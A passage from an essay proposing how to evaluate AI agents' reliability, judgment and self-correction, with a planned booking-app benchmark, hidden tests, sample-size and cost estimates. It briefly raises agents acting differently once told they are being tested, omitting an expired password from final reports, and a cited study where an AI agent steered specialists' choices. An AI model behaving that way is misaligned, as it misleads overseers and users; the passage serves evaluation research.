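where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. The agent with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64 (0.8²), and the one with predictable failures scores 1. In their tests, consistency remained low even for recent models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They used two benchmarks with one harness each, so other work may show a different pattern.

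The arithmetic of the 20-part legal task also applies to long jobs whose steps depend on one another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, each added step cut the success rate by about the same proportion. A ranking based on short tasks can therefore be wrong for long ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks, at 94.9%, but fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%.

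Reporting only an agent's best run can hide its unreliability. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an Opus and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not repeat that score.

Scores for whole benchmarks vary as well. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average, a gap as large as many published improvements. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes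 about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

### A test plan: booking apps from incomplete briefs

The following plan tests all four abilities on one kind of work. In the brief, a pottery studio writes: "People keep ringing up to book a slot. Please make something so they can do it online." It attaches a spreadsheet of last year's bookings. The brief doesn't mention cancellations, reminders or payment, or define a slot, but it gives a few web addresses that the studio's door lock will use to read, make and cancel bookings. These let a program run the same hidden tests on every app, however its builder designed it.

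The team writes 72 such briefs, each for a different business. Half the businesses are familiar, such as hairdressers and tennis courts, and half are unusual, such as a telescope that several schools share. For each brief, the team writes about 30 hidden tests and a sheet of facts about the business. Before it starts, the agent may ask the owner questions, which a program answers from the fact sheet. An app is *acceptable* if it passes every hidden test the team marked as essential, such as one checking that customers cannot see each other's details.

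The agent first writes a draft without running anything. The team then copies the draft and continues in three ways, each with the same budget:

- *Revision without tools:* the agent rereads and changes its code but can't run it.
- *Self-testing:* the agent can run the app, view it in a browser, read the logs and write its own tests.
- *Fresh attempts:* the agent writes two new drafts from the start, then reads all three and picks one.

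The untouched draft is the no-revision condition. Every condition includes the same draft, so an unusually good one can't give any condition an advantage. Fresh attempts control for the extra computing, as voting did in the studies of self-correction. The team repeats the procedure five times for each brief.

Each brief also has a second version in which the obvious choice is wrong. For the studio's booking app, the obvious choice is to refuse a second booking for the same hour, as most booking systems do. In the first version, the studio's spreadsheet shows no overlapping bookings because there is one potter's wheel. The only change in the second version is that there are eight wheels, so the spreadsheet shows up to eight people booked for the same hour. One hidden test tries to make a second booking for the same hour, which the app should refuse in the first version and accept in the second.

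An agent that always follows convention gets every first version right and every second version wrong, so it gets 50% of the versions right but none of the pairs. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Booking apps are common in training data, so a model could build a good ordinary one largely from memory, but memory doesn't help it decide between the two versions. The hidden choice is different for each business, so the agent can't learn one rule that works for all of them.

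To test robustness, the team repeats the self-testing condition with changes. The agent works five times from the second version of each brief, once from each of five rewordings of the first version that keep every fact, and five times from the first version in another harness. The original five runs show how much results vary when nothing changes. In one extra run per brief, the password for the payment service has expired, and the team checks whether the final report mentions it. In another, the team tells the agent that this is a test. If that makes no difference, recognising the test probably has little effect on the agent's behaviour.

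The team also plants two faults in a copy of each draft, one that appears when the app runs and one that can be found only by comparing the draft with the brief. The agent reviews one copy with tools and one without. The team can then see which kinds of fault the agent misses, and can use the unaltered drafts to see how it handles its own mistakes.

### Comparing the apps with professional work

For each brief, one professional developer builds an app in eight hours, with the same information and without AI. A coin toss decides which version the developer gets. Nobody sees both versions, because a developer who had seen one would notice the difference in the other.

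Finding these developers may be the hardest part. When METR repeated its study of programmers' productivity, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which Becker and colleagues think changed who took part. The plan therefore pays $150 an hour, but people willing to work without AI may still differ from the best developers, most of whom now use it.

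Three experts in product design compare each professional's app with two of the agent's self-tested apps for the same version. The team picks those two at random so that it can't select the best runs. For each pair, the experts try both apps with the owner's fact sheet in front of them and choose the one they would deliver. They aren't told who built which app, but afterwards they guess, so that the team can check whether the guesses explain the preferences.

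The experts must not see the agent's explanations of its design, because they might rate how persuasive the agent is instead of rating the app. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent randomly set to favour one of two defensible choices. The specialists made the choice the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, and 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices.

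To test taste, the team collects three more apps for each brief, made by professionals or by models from other companies. Using outside apps removes the bias that models show towards their own work. All three apps pass the essential tests, so the remaining differences are in quality. Three experts judge each of the three possible pairs, 216 in all, and the model judges the same pairs in both orders.

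### How many briefs are enough?

For each brief, the team calculates the share of the five runs that produced an acceptable app in each condition, then the difference between two conditions. With *s* for the standard deviation of that difference across briefs and *d* for the smallest gain worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting the gain takes

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

briefs, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% risk of a false alarm) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). If *s* is 30 points and *d* is 10, *n* is 71, hence the 72 briefs. The 30 points are a guess, and a pilot with ten briefs would give a better figure.

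The pilot would also show whether the briefs are hard enough. If 98% of first drafts are already acceptable, no method can raise that rate by 10 points. The AI Evaluation Digest describes a study in which half of 60 benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

More runs per brief reduce the effect of luck, but only more briefs reduce the risk that the chosen ones were unusual. Results from too few tasks can be very unstable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking would hold with new tasks, harnesses or benchmarks, and concludes that adding tasks doesn't always help.

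With 36 briefs in each group, the comparison of familiar and unusual businesses could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more, if success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points across briefs. All the briefs are also for booking apps. To support a claim about judgment in general, the team would have to repeat the test with a different product, such as a lesson plan or a market report.

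### Results for and against

Before the first run, the team publishes the rules for selecting briefs, the main comparison for each ability and the thresholds in the table. It also decides how to handle broken runs. Liu and Han sensibly score a run that reaches its time or step limit like any other, but leave out a run that stops because the testing system broke.

| Ability | Main comparison | Expected margin | Result in favour | Result against |
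|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting its own errors | Acceptable apps after revision without tools, minus acceptable first drafts | ±7 points | Whole interval above 0 | Whole interval below 10 |
| Testing its own work | Acceptable apps after self-testing, minus acceptable apps from fresh attempts | ±7 points | Whole interval above 0 | Whole interval below 10 |
| Judging as experts do | Model's agreement with experts, minus experts' agreement with each other | ±6 points | Whole interval above −10 | Whole interval below 0 |
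| Choosing well in open-ended work | Share of blind comparisons won against professionals | ±8 points | Whole interval above 40% | Whole interval below 50% |

The 95% intervals are calculated over briefs because runs of the same brief resemble each other. Any result that meets neither condition is undecided. For example, if revision raises the share of acceptable apps by 5 points, with an interval from −2 to 12, the method could be either useless or useful. The 10-point thresholds are a choice, and a team with stricter needs could set smaller ones and use more briefs.

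Three of the abilities need a further check. For self-testing, apps that the agent declares finished must be acceptable much more often than those it reports as incomplete. For expert judgment, the model must agree with the experts more often than a simple rule does, such as "choose the app with more features". For open-ended work, the agent must get both versions of a brief right about as often as we would expect from the professionals' success rate on each version. An agent that ignored the spreadsheet could fail this check and still win the blind comparison overall if its apps were attractive enough. That result would be evidence that the agent is good at building ordinary apps but lacks judgment.

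An ability counts as robust if the success rate falls by less than 10 percentage points with the rewordings and the other harness, and the whole interval for that drop is again within the limit. The team also reports the share of briefs on which all five runs were acceptable. It should report the four verdicts separately, because a combined verdict could easily miss a model that has all four abilities. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting its ability, the team would detect all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

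### What it would cost

Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per attempt at the hard repair tasks in Liu and Han's study. A complete app needs far more code, so the budget allows $2 for a first draft and $6 for each continuation. The main experiment then costs $20 per repetition, or $7,200 in all. The second versions, the rewordings and the other harness add $8,640, and the remaining runs add about $4,000.

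| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs, fact sheets and hidden tests | 72 × 8 hours | $86,400 |
| Apps by professionals | 72 × 8 hours | $86,400 |
| Blind comparisons by experts | 1,080 × 20 minutes | $54,000 |
| Model runs | All conditions | $20,000 |
| Total | | $246,800 |

Paying people makes up over 90% of the total cost, and longer tasks would make that expense larger. Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, even at $50 an hour. If the briefs stay secret, the professionals' apps can be reused as the baseline for later models, which would make those tests much cheaper.

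A small team could test self-correction and self-testing without professionals or expert judges. With 18 briefs, it could detect a gain of 20 points. Writing the briefs and hidden tests would take about 144 hours, and the runs would cost $1,800. For another $720, the team could add the versions in which the obvious choice is wrong, since the hidden tests already contain the right answers. These would show whether the agent notices what makes a business unusual, but not how often a professional would notice it.

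A team that can recruit developers but can't persuade them to work without AI could let everyone use it and randomly assign each developer a newer or older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this design, in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. The same design with one booking brief would show how much more a newer model helps than an older one, but the developers would supply some of the judgment, and one brief is too few to generalise from. Each developer should work on a given brief only once, because *we need to get serious about uplift studies* warns that engineers do much better at a task they have already seen.
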